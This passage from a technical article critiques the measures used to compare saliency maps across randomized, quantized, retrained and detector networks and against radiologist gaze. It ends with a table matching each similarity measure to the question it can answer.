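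This difference may explain a result in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, which reports both measures for its cascade. Randomizing the final classification layer reduced absolute rank correlation more steeply than absolute Pearson correlation. That would happen if the strongest image patches partly kept their places while the order of the weaker ones changed.

This network's design makes some remaining similarity likely. It represents each patch's contribution as a vector $v_i$, and the map is the classifier's weight vector multiplied by each $v_i$. With random classifier weights, the sign of a patch's score is random, but its typical size is still proportional to the length of $v_i$. Patches with long vectors therefore tend to stand out in both absolute maps. Both correlations were below 0.5 and levelled off as more layers became random. The plateau does not show how much of the original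 explanation was left, because there is no reference value for unrelated maps of the same image.

### Compressed networks

Quantization shrinks a network by storing its weights with less precision. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* compares networks with ordinary 32-bit weights to versions with 8-bit weights, which can take 256 values, and 4-bit weights, which can take only 16. The study fine-tuned five convolutional networks to distinguish pizza from steak in 1,250 pictures and motorbikes from bicycles in another 1,000. It then quantized them without further training, choosing the new weights so that each layer's output stayed close to the original.

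The table compares the 32-bit and 4-bit versions, with scores averaged over both sets of pictures. The IoU is for the top 20 per cent of pixels, so unrelated maps would score about 0.11.

| Network | Grad-CAM, SSIM | Grad-CAM, IoU | LIME, Pearson | LIME, SSIM | LIME, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.974 | 0.876 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.951 | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.439 |
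| ResNet18 | 0.694 | 0.482 | 0.556 | 0.485 | 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.733 | 0.506 | 0.284 | 0.242 | 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.559 | 0.426 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.128 |

All the measures rank the networks in the same order for a given explanation method, so an engineer could use any of them to pick DenseNet161 as the most stable. But the measures differ on how much the maps changed. The LIME maps for VGG19 have an SSIM of 0.768, which is high visual similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, but their IoU of 0.439 means that about 39 per cent of the top pixels were replaced. The Grad-CAM maps for EfficientNet-B0 have almost the same IoU, 0.426, but an SSIM of only 0.559. A threshold on SSIM would therefore treat these two cases differently, although they keep nearly the same share of their strongest pixels.

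IoU also reveals small changes that barely affect SSIM. When VGG19 went from 8 to 4 bits, the SSIM between its Grad-CAM maps and those of the 32-bit version fell from 0.980 to 0.951, while the IoU fell from 0.882 to 0.778. Relative to the variation between images, IoU fell more than twice as much as SSIM.

The study interprets correlations as percentages, describing a Pearson correlation of 0.109 as "barely 11% correspondence". But the share of variation that two maps have in common is the squared correlation, which is about 1 per cent here. The IoU of 0.128 is also close to chance. Compression did not preserve EfficientNet-B0's explanations, at least for LIME. The study doesn't compare two LIME runs on the same network, so LIME's random sampling may have contributed to the difference. The near-perfect match for DenseNet161 shows that sampling noise was small for that network, but it could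 be larger for one with less stable outputs.

#### Stable faithfulness scores, different maps

These changes barely affected the faithfulness scores. The study removed the highest-ranked pixels from each image and, in a separate test, added them to a blurred copy, tracking the network's confidence in both. The score is the average confidence while adding pixels minus the average confidence while removing them. For LIME on EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.156 with 32 bits to 0.141 with 4 bits, although the 32-bit and 4-bit maps had almost nothing in common.

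The study takes the stable scores as a sign that quantization hardly changed the features behind the original predictions, but its conclusion states that quantization can substantially alter how a network reaches its decisions. Faithfulness scores cannot show which claim is right, because two maps can highlight different pixels and still produce the same drop in confidence. Equal scores may mean that each map is faithful to its own network, or that both are fairly poor.

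The study also examined images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one did not. On the food pictures, the average Pearson correlation between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 with 8-bit quantization, depending on the network. The study concludes that the quantized networks used different parts of the image, but it does not state which class the maps explain. If each map explains its own network's answer, one shows evidence for pizza and the other for steak. In a task with two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so the maps would tend to correlate negatively even if both networks used the same regions. Computing both maps for the same class would remove this ambiguity.

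### Retrained networks and chest radiographs

Retraining changes a network more than compression does. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tests whether saliency maps for chest radiographs stay similar after retraining. It defines repeatability as the SSIM between maps from two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights, and reproducibility as the SSIM between maps from Inception v3 and a trained DenseNet121.

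The study set 0.5 as its lower baseline. In one set of results, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM exceeded it, and only for repeatability. XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, had the highest repeatability at 0.643, and SmoothGrad had the lowest at 0.176. In the other set, the corresponding figures were 0.836 and 0.270. XRAI, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5 on both tests in that set, and guided backpropagation exceeded it for repeatability.

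These methods could also score well for other reasons. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and SSIM is often high for smooth maps even when they differ. XRAI maps are flat inside each region, so SSIM there depends only on how far apart the two maps' values are. Guided backpropagation partly recovers the radiograph, which is the same for both networks, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by that result. The stability of the two guided methods may therefore come from the same defect that randomization tests detect. SmoothGrad's speckled maps have none of these advantages.

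A baseline of 0.5 for every method doesn't correct for such differences. A separate baseline for each method would be better, such as the SSIM between the two networks' maps for different patients. Similarity above that baseline could still come from the patient's image rather than the networks.

An earlier study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), made the same kind of comparison with Spearman correlation. Grad-CAM maps were the most similar between Inception v3 and DenseNet121, while maps from SmoothGrad and from its combination with integrated gradients were the least similar. SmoothGrad's poor result therefore does not depend on SSIM. But both measures give smooth maps higher scores, so their agreement doesn't show that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method.

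Low repeatability is a practical problem for a doctor whose software highlights a different part of the lung after every update. But it doesn't prove that any of the maps is wrong, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different signs of disease.

### Object detectors and a repeated grid

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the cascade on three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0. They made maps with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each, then measured SSIM on 15 images and scored the changes by eye.

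For Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation maps kept a high SSIM even when every weight was random. The network's structure gave the maps a checkerboard pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues observed that the centre of this grid moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the pattern itself was similar. SSIM compares small windows, and patches of a regular grid look much alike. Top-k overlap on maps blurred enough to remove the grid would have been a better test of whether the highlighted area had moved.

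In this case SSIM and visual inspection agreed. The two guided methods on Faster R-CNN scored 1, compared with 7 for the best combinations. Even so, the paper's discussion states that all methods pass because the maps changed, while its figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. The paper sets no SSIM threshold that would settle the question.

The choice of detector mattered as much as the choice of method. Guided backpropagation responded well on EfficientDet-D0, but that network has no ReLU units for the method to modify, so it returned the ordinary gradient. This result is therefore not evidence of how the method behaves on networks with ReLUs.

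Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained a marine debris detector on random labels and compared its maps with those of a correctly trained one. They scaled each map to between 0 and 1 for display and printed the original range beside it. In their integrated gradients examples, the highest scores of the two networks differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. A similarity measure applied to the scaled maps would not reflect this difference.

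### Turning a map into a probability distribution

Comparisons with human gaze often treat a map as a probability distribution, so that each pixel's score becomes its share of the total. Stefani and colleagues do this in four steps. They resize the map, set negative scores to zero, stretch the result to the range from 0 to 1, and divide by the sum. One of their measures is Jensen–Shannon similarity:

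$$\text{JSS}(P,Q)=1-\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}-\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no pixels.

The conversion discards negative scores and overall magnitude. Suppose four pixels score −6, 1, 2 and 3 in one map and 0, 10, 20 and 30 in another. Both maps become the distribution (0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5), so their similarity is exactly 1, even though the strongest score in the first map counted against the class and the scores add up to 0 in one map and 60 in the other. The stretching step also exaggerates small differences. A nearly even map with the scores 5, 6, 5 and 6 becomes (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which makes two of the pixels appear to contribute nothing.

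Jensen–Shannon similarity is also high for unrelated maps if both are spread out. The distributions (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) have a Pearson correlation of zero but a similarity of 0.985. Two large maps of independent, exponentially distributed noise have an expected similarity of 0.72.

These reference values matter for the gaze study, in which Stefani and colleagues compared several networks' explanation maps for chest radiographs with one radiologist's recorded gaze. The table gives some of the averages for the test images. The vision transformer appears twice, once with all its weights fine-tuned and once with nearly all of them frozen. Vision Mamba is a newer type of network that processes image patches as a sequence.

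| Network and method | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned, LRP | 0.482 | 0.162 |
| Vision transformer, mostly frozen, LRP | 0.653 | −0.043 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.821 | −0.011 |

By Jensen–Shannon similarity, Vision Mamba's saliency maps match the radiologist best, and freezing the transformer improves its match. Pearson correlation reverses both findings. Stefani and colleagues count the effect of freezing as a gain in interpretability, but only the Jensen–Shannon results support this.

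They interpret Vision Mamba's two scores to mean that its map is in the right place but has the wrong intensities there. A short calculation makes this unlikely. Suppose both maps are zero outside a common region that covers a fraction $f$ of the image, and have unrelated scores inside it. If the standard deviation of those scores is $v$ times their mean, the Pearson correlation over the whole image is

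$$r=\frac{1-f}{1+v^2-f}$$

With exponential noise, $v=1$. If the region covers half the image, the correlation is 0.33, because both maps are higher inside the region than outside it. The correlation approaches zero only as the region grows to fill the image. The Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.72 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a shared region from two maps spread over the whole image. Vision Mamba's correlation was close to zero on most individual radiographs, which suggests a map spread widely over the image. Stefani and colleagues are right, though, that reporting only Jensen–Shannon similarity would have hidden the problem.

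### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Did all the pixels keep their order, including the sign of their scores? | Spearman or Kendall correlation on signed maps | The score of unrelated maps, and the version of Kendall's measure |
| Are the strongest pixels the same? | Top-k overlap, with matching signs if signs matter | The value of $k$ and the overlap expected by chance |
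| Are the strongest pixels in nearly the same place? | Top-k overlap that tolerates small shifts | The tolerance, and the score of unrelated maps with the same tolerance |
| Did the strong scores keep their relative sizes? | Pearson correlation on raw signed scores | The result without the few most extreme pixels |
| Do the maps have similar local patterns? | SSIM | Window size, data range, scaling, and the score of unrelated maps from the same method |
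| Do the maps contain edges in the same directions? | HOG similarity | Cell size, block normalization, and whether the bins cover a half or a full circle |
| Is the positive evidence distributed like human gaze? | Jensen–Shannon similarity together with Pearson correlation | How much negative evidence the conversion removed, and the score of a completely even map |
| Did the explanation become weaker or stronger overall? | The sum and second moment of each map before scaling | The change in the class score |
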